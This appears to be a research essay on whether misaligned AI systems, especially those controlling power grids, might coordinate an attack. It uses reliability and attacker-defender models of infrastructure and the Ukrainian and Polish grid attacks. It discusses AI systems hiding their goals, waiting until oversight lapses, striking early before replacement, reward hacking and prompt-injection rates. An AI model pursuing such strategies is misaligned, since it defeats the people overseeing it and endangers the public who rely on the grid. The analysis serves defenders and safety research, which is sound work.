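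Copies of a model share most of the features that Rausand lists as sources of common failure, including the same design, software and procedures. Their β could be far higher than the standard's range for valves and sensors, but nobody appears to have measured it for defection. Measuring it would require records of many confirmed defections and of what the other instances were doing at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evidence from deployed systems of failures among interacting agents, including correlated failures, "remains limited". Staged opportunities to defect could provide an estimate only if the copies did not recognise the test.

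Unlike a valve's β, the β of a group of AI systems might not even be stable, because a war could move the group from almost independent to almost unanimous in a day. The model also assumes that a failure affects either one component or all of them, so it cannot represent six controllers out of ten joining an attack. Rausand describes other models that allow such intermediate cases, but they need more parameters, which would be at least as hard to estimate for AI.

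### When some of the actions fail

Suppose that no warning comes and the attack goes ahead. It consists of ten actions, such as tripping ten plants, and at least eight must work. The table shows the chance that the attack succeeds, both when the actions are independent and when they all succeed or fail together.

| Chance that each action works | Attack succeeds if actions are independent | Attack succeeds if all ten share one fate |
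|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 70% | 38% | 70% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |

Correlation between actions helps a weak attacker a great deal but slightly hurts a strong one. When actions are independent, the number that work tends to stay near its average. The weakest attacker averages five successes, well short of the eight it needs, so its attack nearly always fails. If all ten actions succeed or fail together, its attack succeeds half the time. The strongest attacker already averages nine successes, so it gains little when all ten actions work, but its attack fails when none do. Independent and correlated actions give the same chance of a successful attack when each action has about an 87% chance of working.

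That crossover depends on the requirement that eight actions succeed. If any three could bring down the grid, independent actions with a 50% chance each would succeed about 95% of the time, and correlation would cut this to 50%. If all ten were necessary, correlation would help any attacker whose actions each had less than a 100% chance of success. Defenders therefore need to know how much damage the grid can absorb to tell whether correlation makes an attack more likely to succeed.

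A small improvement in reliability can turn a weak attacker into a strong one. Suppose each action takes twenty steps and no mistake can be undone. If each step works 98% of the time, an action works 67% of the time, and an attack that needs at least eight of ten independent actions to work succeeds about 30% of the time. If each step works 99.5% of the time, the attack succeeds about 94% of the time. Protection that relies on attackers making mistakes could disappear quickly as models improve.

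*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether copies of a model would fail in the same way. The researchers typically ran each model at least 30 times on the same question or task. They split its errors into bias, where the model makes the same mistake each time, and variance, where its mistakes differ from run to run. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample.

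If ten copies attempt the same action, bias would tend to make them fail together and variance would make them fail separately. The result suggests that failures in a long and difficult attack would be scattered, as in the table's independent column, which would help defenders if the attacker is weak. But the study tested models released in 2025 or earlier on tasks such as exam questions and software repairs, and none of them was trying to attack anyone. The result also concerns the type of error, not the amount. Larger models made fewer errors overall, even where variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces variance, and an attacker with many copies could use the same method to check a plan before carrying it out.

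Combining the two models shows that, with the numbers used here, correlated timing helps the attacker far more than correlated execution. In this example, any warning stops the attack, 1,000 systems are waiting as before, and each of the ten actions has a 70% chance of working. If both timing and execution are independent, the attack escapes detection and succeeds about 2% of the time. If the ten actions succeed or fail together, this rises to about 3.5%. If instead the systems share a single trigger and the actions remain independent, it rises to 38%.

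### From a warning to a response

All of this assumes that a warning stops the attack. In practice, people have to notice the early move, understand that it was deliberate and respond. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree about whether people would detect misaligned AI before it was in control.

Defenders may find it harder to recognize an early move as an attack than to notice that something went wrong. If 5% of the 1,000 systems malfunction innocently while the others wait, there will be about fifty accidents alongside ten early moves, so an engineer who investigates one incident has a one in six chance of finding a defection. If operators treated every incident as an attack, they would shut down useful systems needlessly five times out of six, and after a few false alarms they may stop investigating.

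Suppose that people understand half of the early moves they catch, and act on half of those they understand. If they judge each incident independently, the chance of an effective response is about 53%. But a company or government usually has one policy for all such incidents. If it has a 25% chance of taking them all seriously and otherwise dismisses them all, the chance of an effective response is about 24%. More early movers would help in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

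Christiano was pessimistic about this step. In his talk to researchers, he guessed that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family, people would keep using language models. He thought a warning as clear as an AI taking over a whole country was unlikely. A system wrecking a server was more likely, and people would have to recognize its resemblance to something much worse. He was more hopeful about laboratory demonstrations. If the danger is real, he thought there was a very good chance that researchers would produce fairly compelling ones, although people would still have to connect them with systems in ordinary use.

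Switching off an early mover that was caught reduces the number of potential attackers from 1,000 to 999. The warning is valuable only if it also leads people to examine the other systems, restrict their access or replace them.

### Whether punishment teaches patience

Christiano warned that training the bad behaviour away, the most tempting response, might end the small failures without removing the motive. He describes a range of misbehaviour, from flattering people, through writing code to fool their tests and false logs to hide errors, to taking control so that nobody can correct the record. Suppose a system in this range wrecks a server and its developers penalise it. The system could learn not to misbehave, or it could equally learn to misbehave only when nobody will be able to penalise it afterwards. Either lesson would let it avoid the penalty, and Christiano thought it very unclear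 which one training would produce.

Christiano doubted that people would see misbehaviour grow steadily more serious, because a system that learned the second lesson would stop taking half-measures. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a wider view that fits this argument, in which future systems would have an incentive to hide their real objective until people could no longer interfere.

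Training can also select for patience without any system learning to be patient. If developers test many candidate models and discard those that misbehave, the models they keep will include the aligned ones and any misaligned ones that happened to wait.

In the warning formula, patience lowers e, each system's chance of moving early. If training cuts that chance from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of a warning falls from 95% to 26%. At 0.01%, it is 3%. The formula describes only systems that are still waiting to attack, so fewer early moves are not the good news they would be if training had also removed the motive.

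A quiet period is still evidence against hasty misaligned systems, but it doesn't help distinguish aligned systems from patient misaligned ones. Suppose a developer starts out 80% confident that a model family is aligned, and gives a 10% chance that it is misaligned and hasty and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and patient. The developer deploys 1,000 instances and sees no warning. If hasty systems would have given a warning 95% of the time, the probability that the family is misaligned and hasty falls to about 0.5%. The probability that it is aligned rises to 88%, and the probability that it is misaligned and patient rises to 11%.

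Christiano supported this worry with reasoning but offered no experiment. It applies only if a system is at first careless enough to get caught and later shrewd enough to work out which offences people will miss. Penalties might teach it restraint before it reaches that point. Many penalties on varied offences also seem more likely to teach general restraint than a few penalties on one kind. But the more reliably developers catch small offences and miss large ones, the more closely the system's experience fits the lesson that it should avoid only the offences people will catch.

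Developers could reduce the risk by keeping some incidents out of training. Christiano hoped that if something really bad happened, people would not just add it to the training data as another example of what to avoid. The excluded offences can then serve as a test. If the system stops committing them after training on other offences, that is some evidence that it learned more than a list of things people catch.

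### Whether rivalry forces early moves

An opposing argument is that waiting would be too risky for misaligned systems. Each would be competing with other misaligned systems that had different goals, and new ones would keep arriving. A system that waits may become more capable of defeating people, but it will also have more rivals to defeat afterwards.

In the simplest version, a system's chance of getting what it wants is

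P(t)/N(t)

where P(t) is the chance that an attack on people at time t would succeed, and N(t) is the number of equally strong contenders for control. Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles each year, while N starts at one and grows by half each year. The system does best to wait nearly seven years, until P reaches 100%, when its overall chance is about 7%. If the growth rates are the other way round, waiting a year cuts its chance from 1% to 0.75%, so it should attack at once despite the terrible odds. The weakest systems, which improve most slowly, would be the most desperate. People would then see a stream of doomed attacks.

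The prospect of replacement also gives a misaligned system a reason to act early. Developers update their models often, and an update may change a model's goals. If a system has a probability h of being replaced each month, waiting is better than acting now only if its chance of success grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − h) a month. If h is 8%, replacement comes after about a year on average, and the chance of success must grow by nearly 9% a month. The risk of shutdown has a similar effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a possible security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down, which gives each side a reason to act first.

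By the same argument, alliances between such systems would break down. In one illustration, two systems that both wait score 50 each. If one strikes first, it scores 51 and the other scores 10. If both strike, they score 20 each. Striking is better for each system whatever the other does, so both strike and end up worse off than if both had waited. A system also has a reason to report its rivals to people, or even to provoke one into a visible failure so that governments slow the development of new AI.

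These conclusions are sensitive to the numbers. In the alliance example, striking first scores only one point more than waiting when the other system waits. If the first striker scored 49, two systems that expected each other to wait would both wait. The formula for waiting also treats every new system as an enemy with an equal chance of winning. If building advanced AI required enormous facilities, there would be few rivals, and waiting would remain the better choice for longer.

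Systems with different goals would not need to hurry if they could agree to share the prize. Wars between people show that such bargains can fail because the parties hide information or cannot trust each other's promises. The binding promises that Yudkowsky describes probably require superhuman abilities.

Another reply is that copies of one model that want the same result in the world count as one contender. A successor that inherits their goals doesn't threaten them, so they could wait through several updates before acting. Rivalry is much stronger between model families.

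Training may also remove the early movers that rivalry produces. A weak system that attacks at 1% odds will usually fail, and its developers will penalise the behaviour or discard the model. The remaining systems will be those that are under less pressure to act early or judge their chances more accurately. Rivalry and selection for patience could therefore both operate, so that weak systems often attack and fail while strong ones wait. Defenders would then learn little about the intentions of more capable systems from the early movers they catch.

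## Infrastructure studies: random faults, optimal attackers and real attacks

The calculation in which an attack needed eight successful actions out of ten treated the ten plants as interchangeable. On a real grid, the damage depends on which components fail together, how much spare capacity is left and what the operators do next. Engineers have long modelled these factors for equipment faults and storms, and some began modelling terrorist attacks after September 2001. Their models define the worst-case assumption precisely and give some idea of how much more harm a perfectly coordinated attack does than random failures.

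### Random faults

Traditional reliability analysis treats failures as chance events. A power grid has "N − 1 security" if it can meet all demand after losing any single component. According to *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006), an operator may check this thousands of times a day. Engineers also look for the smallest combinations of failures that would disrupt a system, and consider the system robust if those combinations are unlikely enough.

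This works for random failures because they are not aimed at weak points. Two lines with rare, independent faults will hardly ever be out of service together, but that low probability does not apply if an attacker can cut both.

Storms fall in between, since one storm can destroy many neighbouring lines. Gold and Cohen (2013), in *Coping with Physical Attacks on Random Network Structures*, describe earlier work by Neumayer and Modiano that compared independent link failures in a communications network with a disaster that destroyed everything inside a randomly placed circle. Each link had the same chance of failing in both cases, but the effects on the network were fundamentally different.

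### The optimal attacker

An attacker-defender model, also called an interdiction model, replaces chance with an opponent. The attacker has a limited budget and chooses the affordable attack that causes the greatest loss, knowing that the operator will then run whatever is left as well as possible. Brown and colleagues write the problem as

max<sub>x ∈ X</sub> min<sub>y ∈ Y(x)</sub> cy

The attack plan, x, is a list of ones and zeros, with x<sub>k</sub> = 1 if the attacker disables component k and 0 otherwise. X is the set of plans that the attacker has the resources to carry out, such as all plans that disable at most two components. The operator's decisions, y, include how much power to generate at each plant, how much to send along each line and which customers to cut off. Y(x) is the set of decisions that are still possible after the attack. The list c gives the cost of one unit of each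 activity, with a heavy penalty for unmet demand, so cy is the total cost of running the damaged system. The operator chooses y to minimize that cost, and the attacker chooses x to make the minimum as high as possible.

Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts and gets its power through three feeders, which can carry 50, 40 and 30 megawatts. If the two largest fail, only 30 megawatts get through and the town is 70 short. The shortfall is 60 if the largest and smallest fail, and 50 if the two smallest fail. So two random failures cause an average shortfall of 60 megawatts, while an optimal attacker who disables two feeders causes a shortfall of 70.

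Now suppose the attacker aims at the worst pair, but each strike succeeds only 60% of the time, independently of the other. There is a 36% chance that both succeed, a 24% chance that only the 50 feeder fails, which costs the town 30, and a 24% chance that only the 40 feeder fails, which costs 20. The expected loss is

0.36 × 70 + 0.24 × 30 + 0.24 × 20 = 37.2

Good planning therefore adds 10 to the loss in this example, but poor execution reduces it by nearly 33. Each strike would have to succeed about 89% of the time for the planned attack to do as much harm, on average, as two random failures. This comparison assumes that both random failures happen, which would be rare. If the two strikes always succeed or fail together, the expected loss from the planned attack rises from 37.2 to 42.

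The 60% could also represent the chance that an AI controller takes part in the attack. The arithmetic is the same whether a controller abstains or its breaker sticks, as long as an abstaining controller doesn't warn anybody.

In larger networks, the choice of targets can matter much more. *Vulnerability and Protection of Critical Infrastructures* (Latora and Marchiori) measured how efficiently the 13 routers in a Canadian internet backbone could reach each other. Losing one router in Winnipeg cut efficiency by 47%, and losing another Winnipeg router instead cut it by 41%. These were the two most damaging single losses, but losing both routers cut efficiency by only 57%, which made them the tenth-worst pair. The worst pair was the first Winnipeg router and one in Montreal, at 79%. Two attackers who each picked the most damaging single target would choose the same router and cut efficiency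 by 47%. On this network, planning together would raise the damage by about two thirds, even if every attack succeeded in both cases.

The "attacker" in such a model need not have intentions. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics for natural disasters. For hurricane damage of a given size, it calculates which disabled assets would cause the most harm once failures spread, for example from a substation to the mobile-phone towers that need its power, and from those towers to other substations. The result is a worst case, even though hurricanes don't choose their targets. Similarly, a grid owner could use the worst-case assumption for AI without believing that AI systems would ever plan anything together.

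### Choosing what to protect

A defender who can act in advance adds a third level to the problem:

min<sub>w ∈ W</sub> max<sub>x ∈ X(w)</sub> min<sub>y ∈ Y(x)</sub> cy

Here w is the protection plan, with w<sub>k</sub> = 1 if the defender hardens component k. W is the set of plans within the defender's budget, and X(w) is the set of attacks that remain possible under plan w. In this defender-attacker-defender model, the defender protects some components, the attacker sees which ones and attacks others, and the operator then runs what still works as well as possible.

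If the town can make one feeder invulnerable, the largest is the best choice under all three assumptions used so far, but the benefit depends on the assumption.

| Threat | Loss with no protection | Loss after protecting the 50 feeder | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random feeders fail | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Optimal attack on two feeders | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Optimal targets, each strike 60% likely to succeed | 37 | 25 | 12 |

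Protection saves more against random faults than against the optimal attacker, who switches to the other two feeders. In these three cases, the assumption affects how much the town should be willing to pay but not what it should buy.

A town that considered only single faults might spend its money differently. Suppose the 50 feeder fails on one day a year, the 40 feeder on two days and the 30 feeder, an old line, on ten. Their yearly losses are then 30, 40 and 100 megawatt-days, so the town would protect the old line. It would still lose 70 megawatts in an optimal attack on two feeders, the same as without that protection.

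Protecting every target of the worst possible attack can waste money. Brown and colleagues tested this strategy on a hypothetical grid with 48 buses, the points where power lines meet. The attacker could cut four lines, and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour. Protecting all four of its targets, and using the other four protections as well as possible, reduced the cost of the worst remaining attack to $538,000 an hour. That was almost 28% more than the $421,000 under the best plan, which protected only two of the original four targets. The other two were no longer worth attacking, because they had been valuable to the attacker only as part of the original combination.

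Protection also helps some systems much more than others. Brown and colleagues examined the Louisiana part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, where destroying the two storage sites would stop all deliveries. If the defender protected a backbone of critical components, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven others to cut output below half. Brown and colleagues found that road networks are remarkably robust, fuel pipelines are highly fragile and most other systems fall in between.

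### How much damage the worst attacks do

*Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2004) applied the attacker-defender model to a standard test grid with a demand of 2,850 megawatts. The attackers were a group of six. One person could bring down a line, two could destroy a transformer, and three could destroy a bus or a whole substation. The plan that cut the most power hit six lines and left 1,373 megawatts, or 48% of demand, unmet.

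A different plan did more harm once the researchers counted repair time, which they assumed to be three days for a damaged line and 32 days for a destroyed transformer or large substation. The most harmful plan they found concentrated on two substations and cut supply by 557,712 megawatt-hours, equal to about eight days of the grid's entire demand. When they made those substations invulnerable, the most harmful plan they found cut supply by 272,160 megawatt-hours, about half as much. Their search method did not guarantee finding the worst attack, so the true maximum could be higher in both cases.

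Five years later, Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, studied a real regional US grid with more than 5,000 buses and a demand of nearly 70,000 megawatts. They gave the attacker a budget in which attacking a line used one unit, a bus two and a substation three. With 15 units, an attack on six lines, three buses and one substation cut nearly 8,400 megawatts at peak, about 12% of demand. The true maximum for that budget could be up to about 11% higher. An attacker with the same budget who wanted to maximise the total energy lost would hit five substations, which would cause less disruption at first but almost five times the energy loss by the time repairs were complete.

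So six units of effort removed nearly half the small grid's supply, while 15 removed an eighth of the large grid's. The share at risk depends on how the attacker's reach grows with the grid. If the grid doubled in size, a group of six terrorists would not grow with it, but an AI model that still runs a tenth of the plants would run twice as many.

The damage also rose unevenly with the budget. Successive three-unit increases raised the peak loss by 60%, 102%, 39%, 33% and 14%. If the same held for AI systems joining an attack, a few extra participants might double the damage at one point and add little at another. Predicting the damage would therefore require a model of the grid as well as an estimate of how many systems would join.

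Choosing the best protection is harder than finding the worst attack. In 2009, Salmeron and colleagues could not solve the three-level problem for a grid of that size. They suggested that utilities instead compare a few affordable protection plans by calculating the worst attack under each. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for solving a three-level model of a transport network.

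### The argument for planning against the worst

Brown and colleagues accept that real attackers may not know a system perfectly or carry out a perfect plan. They still assume both, and call this assumption "strong but prudent" because an attacker who knows less or makes mistakes can do no more harm than the modelled one. They were also unwilling to rely on attackers' ignorance. Teams of military officers analysed about 70 real systems using only public sources, which often contained everything an attacker would need.

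Brown and colleagues also told the people who run civilian infrastructure to plan for what is possible, because they lack military planners' long experience of judging what an enemy is likely to do. Salmeron and colleagues add that nobody can be sure of an attacker's motives before the attack, and that a wrong guess could leave the defender open to a devastating attack. Both points apply at least as well to misaligned AI systems, because their goals may be stranger than a terrorist's and defenders have no record of past attacks by them to learn from.

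The claim that a real attacker can do no more damage than the modelled worst case holds only within the model. The defender has to guess the attacker's budget, and if the guess is too low, the model underestimates the worst case. Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of budgets. The grid models also leave out cascading failures, in which the loss of one line overloads others within minutes. Salmeron and colleagues defend this because operators can reverse most of a cascade within hours or days, while replacing transformers may take weeks or months. That is reasonable for attacks with bombs, but much less so for an attacker who switches equipment off without destroying it, because a cascade might then cause most of the damage.

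Bier and Gutfraind question whether knowing the worst attack helps much. In Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, they point to earlier work by Bier and colleagues, which found that hardening even a significant share of a power grid may not greatly reduce the damage from an intelligent attack. They propose measuring a system's "defensibility" as

D(a, b) = [V(a, b) − V(a, 0)] / U

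where U is the full value of the system, V(a, b) is the value that survives when the attacker makes an effort a and the defender an effort b, and V(a, 0) is the value that survives with no defence. D is therefore the share of the system's value that the defence saves.

Their main example uses estimates of property losses from terrorism in ten American cities. The losses total $719 million, including $413 million in New York. With no defence, a single optimal attack hits New York and 43% of the value survives. If the defender protects New York, the attack hits Chicago instead and 84% survives. Averaged over every level of protection from one city to all ten, defence saved 53% of the value against an optimal attacker and less than 9% against one who struck at random. In an artificial system whose targets were closer in value, it saved 2.5% and 5.9% respectively.

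These results are compatible with the halving that Salmeron and colleagues found. Hardening works well against an optimal attacker when a few targets matter far more than the rest, as the two substations did. The artificial system is more like ten equally important plants, where hardening three would mostly shift the attack to the other seven.

### Attackers who fall short of the optimum

Several models restrict the attacker or make the attacker less certain of success. These assumptions nearly always lower the estimated damage, but they change the recommended protection much less often.

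#### Credible attacks

The organisation responsible for the reliability of North American grids has urged planners to consider only credible combinations of failures, without formally defining "credible". Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems*, tried two definitions. One requires all the targets to lie within a certain distance of each other, and the other requires the attacked lines to be connected. Both classify each attack as credible or not, without giving it a probability.

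On a model of the western grid with 240 buses, an unrestricted attacker who cut two lines caused 14% more loss than one confined to a single area. With six lines, the unrestricted attacker caused about twice as much. Much of the harm in the larger worst cases therefore comes from attacks on distant targets, and a planner who ruled these out would concentrate on clusters of neighbouring lines. That makes sense for a tornado or a team in a van, but little sense for copies of an AI model, which can act in distant places as easily as in neighbouring ones.

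#### Strikes that may fail

In stochastic interdiction, the attacker knows that strikes may fail and maximises the expected loss, such as the 37.2 in the feeder example. Giving every strike the same 60% chance of success did not change the worst pair of feeders. But if guards reduce the chance of success at the 50 feeder to 30%, the expected loss is 24.6 from attacking the two largest feeders and 25.2 from attacking the two smaller ones, so the attacker should switch to the smaller pair.

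The recommendation therefore depends on whether some targets are harder to disable than others. A uniform discount for poor execution reduces the expected loss from every pair here without changing their order. But an AI controller's chance of taking part may well differ between plants, for example if some have a full night crew and others run unattended. Defenders would need to know those differences to improve on the worst-case plan, and a small error could lead them to choose the wrong feeders.

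#### Random choice of targets

Choosing targets at random can make an attacker stronger. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) considers an attacker who does this and an operator who knows the probabilities but must route supplies before the targets are drawn. It proves that this attacker does as well as one who can see the routing in advance. If the attacker removes two links, the operator can end up delivering as little as a third of what it could if it saw the damage before choosing the routes.

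The feeders show a mild version of this. If the attacker can disable one feeder and the operator can reroute power afterwards, the worst loss is 30. If the operator must fix the flows beforehand, the safest choice is to send 35, 35 and 30 through the three feeders. The town then always loses 35 if the attacker picks one of the first two at random. The operator should therefore spread the load more evenly and be able to reroute quickly. These recommendations would not follow from a model that assumes perfect rerouting.

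#### Unknown aims

An attacker may not care about the same things as the defender. Bier and Gutfraind describe a defender who protects the airports with the most departures and an attacker who chooses airports in the most populous cities. The defender protects Chicago first, which achieves nothing because the attacker was always going to hit Los Angeles. On average, defence saved about 5% of departures, compared with 11% when both sides ranked the airports the same way. However, the attacks generally did less damage because the attacker was not trying to hit the busiest airports.

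The worst-case plan therefore still protects against an attacker with unusual aims, but it wastes some of the money. Protecting what the attacker seems to want might do better, or it might push the attacker towards something the defender values more. The trading system that wants to accumulate money and the plant controllers that want to shut off the power would choose quite different targets. Unless defenders have good evidence about which kind of attacker they face, the ranking by damage is probably the better guide.

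#### Limited knowledge

Hiding information from attackers can help, though perhaps less than defenders would hope. Gold and Cohen used only population data to estimate where an attack on American communications networks would do the most harm, since cables and stations tend to be where people are. Surprise may be more effective. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues found that visible patrols and sensors raised the chance of detecting an intruder from 4% to at most 11%. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%, but Brown and colleagues expected this advantage to fade as intruders learned about the hidden defenses.

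### Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025

Real attacks on several energy sites at once are rare. Two of them can be compared with the models.

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, reported in February 2016 that the attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. The intruders remotely used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers, and sabotaged equipment that staff would have used to recover. Three other organisations had suffered break-ins but no effects on their operations. Staff restored power within several hours, largely by operating the breakers by hand.

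The attack was well timed, and all three companies lost supply. But the outage affected a small share of the country's more than 40 million people and ended the same day. The intruders had reached local distribution networks but not the high-voltage lines that carry power across the country, and staff could reverse what they had done to the breakers. In the models of Salmeron and colleagues, by contrast, the largest losses of energy come from damage to transformers that take weeks to replace.

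The Polish attack was broader but had less effect. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers on the morning and afternoon of 29 December 2025. Their aim was purely destructive, and they struck during snowstorms and low temperatures. Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reported that the team concluded one group was responsible for all of the incidents.

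Neither electricity nor heat supplies failed. The attackers damaged systems at the renewable sites and disrupted communications with them. At the heat plant, they had spent a long time stealing data and moving through the network, but the software meant to destroy the plant's data did not work, according to Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. The same article describes the manufacturer as probably a target of opportunity, which is inconsistent with an attacker choosing the most damaging combination of targets.

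Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the most harm either group could have done with its access. For Poland, the maximum would presumably include at least some loss of heat at the large plant during a cold spell, but no supply was lost. For Ukraine, the maximum is harder to judge, but the intruders got into six organisations and caused outages at three. If the Polish investigators are right that a single group ran the attack in Poland, it fell short because of failed execution and a grid that kept working when parts of it were damaged, not because allies disagreed.

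Two cases are too few to establish how much to lower worst-case estimates in general. The attackers may have wanted to send a message rather than cause as much harm as possible, and slightly better software might have changed the outcome at the heat plant. Still, the Polish case supports the view that an attack directed by one decision-maker can be far from optimal.

It also shows that a warning can take months to understand. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) revealed that attackers had hit a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first. The investigation took more than three months and uncovered a previously unobserved route into the plant. If an AI controller defected early at one plant, its operators might notice the damage at once but still need months to establish the cause, which would give the other controllers time to act.

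### AI systems that already run the equipment

Few AI systems control grid equipment today, and neither the models nor the two attacks involve any that do. They are therefore only indirect evidence about defecting AI, and some parts transfer better than others.

The description of the grid applies fully to attacks by AI systems. The town loses 70 when its two largest feeders go down, whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI controller disables them, and the most harmful combinations may still not be made up of the most harmful single losses. Those combinations are also fairly easy to find. In 2009, Salmeron and colleagues needed about an hour on an ordinary laptop to find a near-worst attack on a grid with 5,000 buses. Systems able to run power plants could probably do the same if they had the data, but getting enough of them to take part would be harder.

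The assumed limit on simultaneous attacks needs the most revision for AI attackers. Brown and colleagues suggested that ten simultaneous attacks on substations in one region might be a suitably cautious limit for terrorists. That limit reflects how many people a group can recruit, equip and move without being caught. AI controllers are already in place, so their attack is limited by how much equipment they control. If one model family ran 200 substations, a limit of ten would be far too low for a worst case.

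The equivalent of a credible attack would then use only equipment run by the same family. Suppose one family controls the 50 and 30 feeders and another controls the 40 feeder. The town loses 60 in the worst attack by a single family, but it can lose the full 100 if the two families act together. On a large grid, the difference could be much bigger or could disappear, depending on how the families are distributed. This restriction has better support than one based on distance, because the theory gives stronger reasons to expect joint action within a family than between families.

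The models also assume a loyal operator, which could make their worst case too mild. The inner part of the formula, min<sub>y ∈ Y(x)</sub> cy, represents an operator doing their best to keep power flowing after the attack. If an AI system does that job and defects, it could refuse to reroute power or cut off the remaining customers. After an attack on only the two largest feeders, the town would then lose 100 instead of 70. An upper bound for AI defection has to include the systems that manage the recovery as possible attackers.

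The record of failed break-ins is less reassuring for a similar reason. The Ukrainian and Polish attackers had to get in, stay hidden, learn how unfamiliar equipment worked and install their own tools. An AI controller that runs a plant already has authorized access and information about how the equipment works, and some harmful commands would look much like its normal ones. Its attack could still fail because of a stuck breaker, a safety device that works without software or a mistaken view of the wider grid, but defenders would lose many of the chances they have to stop an outsider.

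Controllers may be less able than saboteurs to cause lasting physical damage. A plant that an AI system has switched off can restart once people regain control, so the peak loss is probably a better guide than the weeks of lost energy in the models that include repairs. This depends on equipment protection that the AI system cannot override and on staff who know how to run the plant without the AI system. In Ukraine, the companies still had people who could go to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

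## Experiments on whether AI models fail alike and cooperate

A town that splits its feeders between two model families gains protection only if the families are unlikely to attack it together. That depends on how alike models from different developers are, and on whether misaligned systems would cooperate given the chance. Researchers have studied both questions with existing models, mostly in exams, games and simulated businesses. No experiment has closely resembled a mass defection, so the results are indirect evidence.

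### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by asking several teams to write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the programs' outputs. This works only if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Students working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

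Language models from different companies could be even more alike, given how much training text they share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, using thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

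Using a second company's model reduced the overlap only slightly. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company matched more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and about 7 on the larger one. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend continues, a grid owner who buys from two developers may get less variety as models improve.

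Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% received none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but the firms' decisions were far from independent even though they used a variety of models.

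*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters make errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their predictions cuts the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with about half for typical human forecasters and two thirds if the errors were independent. However, part of the correlation may come from the questions, because surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

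The exam results have a similar weakness. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also choose them more often than chance. The measure leaves out cases in which only one model is wrong, so it can't be used to estimate β for the beta-factor model. Most importantly, the exams record honest mistakes, and two models that both misread a chemistry question may behave differently when they have an opportunity to cheat.

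### How much models differ in bad behaviour

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking, where an AI agent gets a good score without really doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

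CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also found large differences. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5 cheated less on Gray Swan's test, in 4.1% of runs, so the exact rate depends on the scenarios, but Claude did well and Grok badly on both tests. According to CyberScoop, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that cheating was unrelated to capability and attributed it to training and alignment techniques.

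Models can also have different weaknesses. Gray Swan tested models against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers took control of the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in 2.3% of cases, and of the worst, an Nvidia model, in 94.3%. A hidden instruction that spread across the internet might therefore affect different models than a situation that encouraged cheating would.

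This is decent evidence that a trigger that makes most instances of one family misbehave could leave most instances of another unaffected. It doesn't show that the families would fail independently, because Astra's rare lapses might all occur in scenarios where Gemini also cheats. The published rates aren't enough to tell whether they do.

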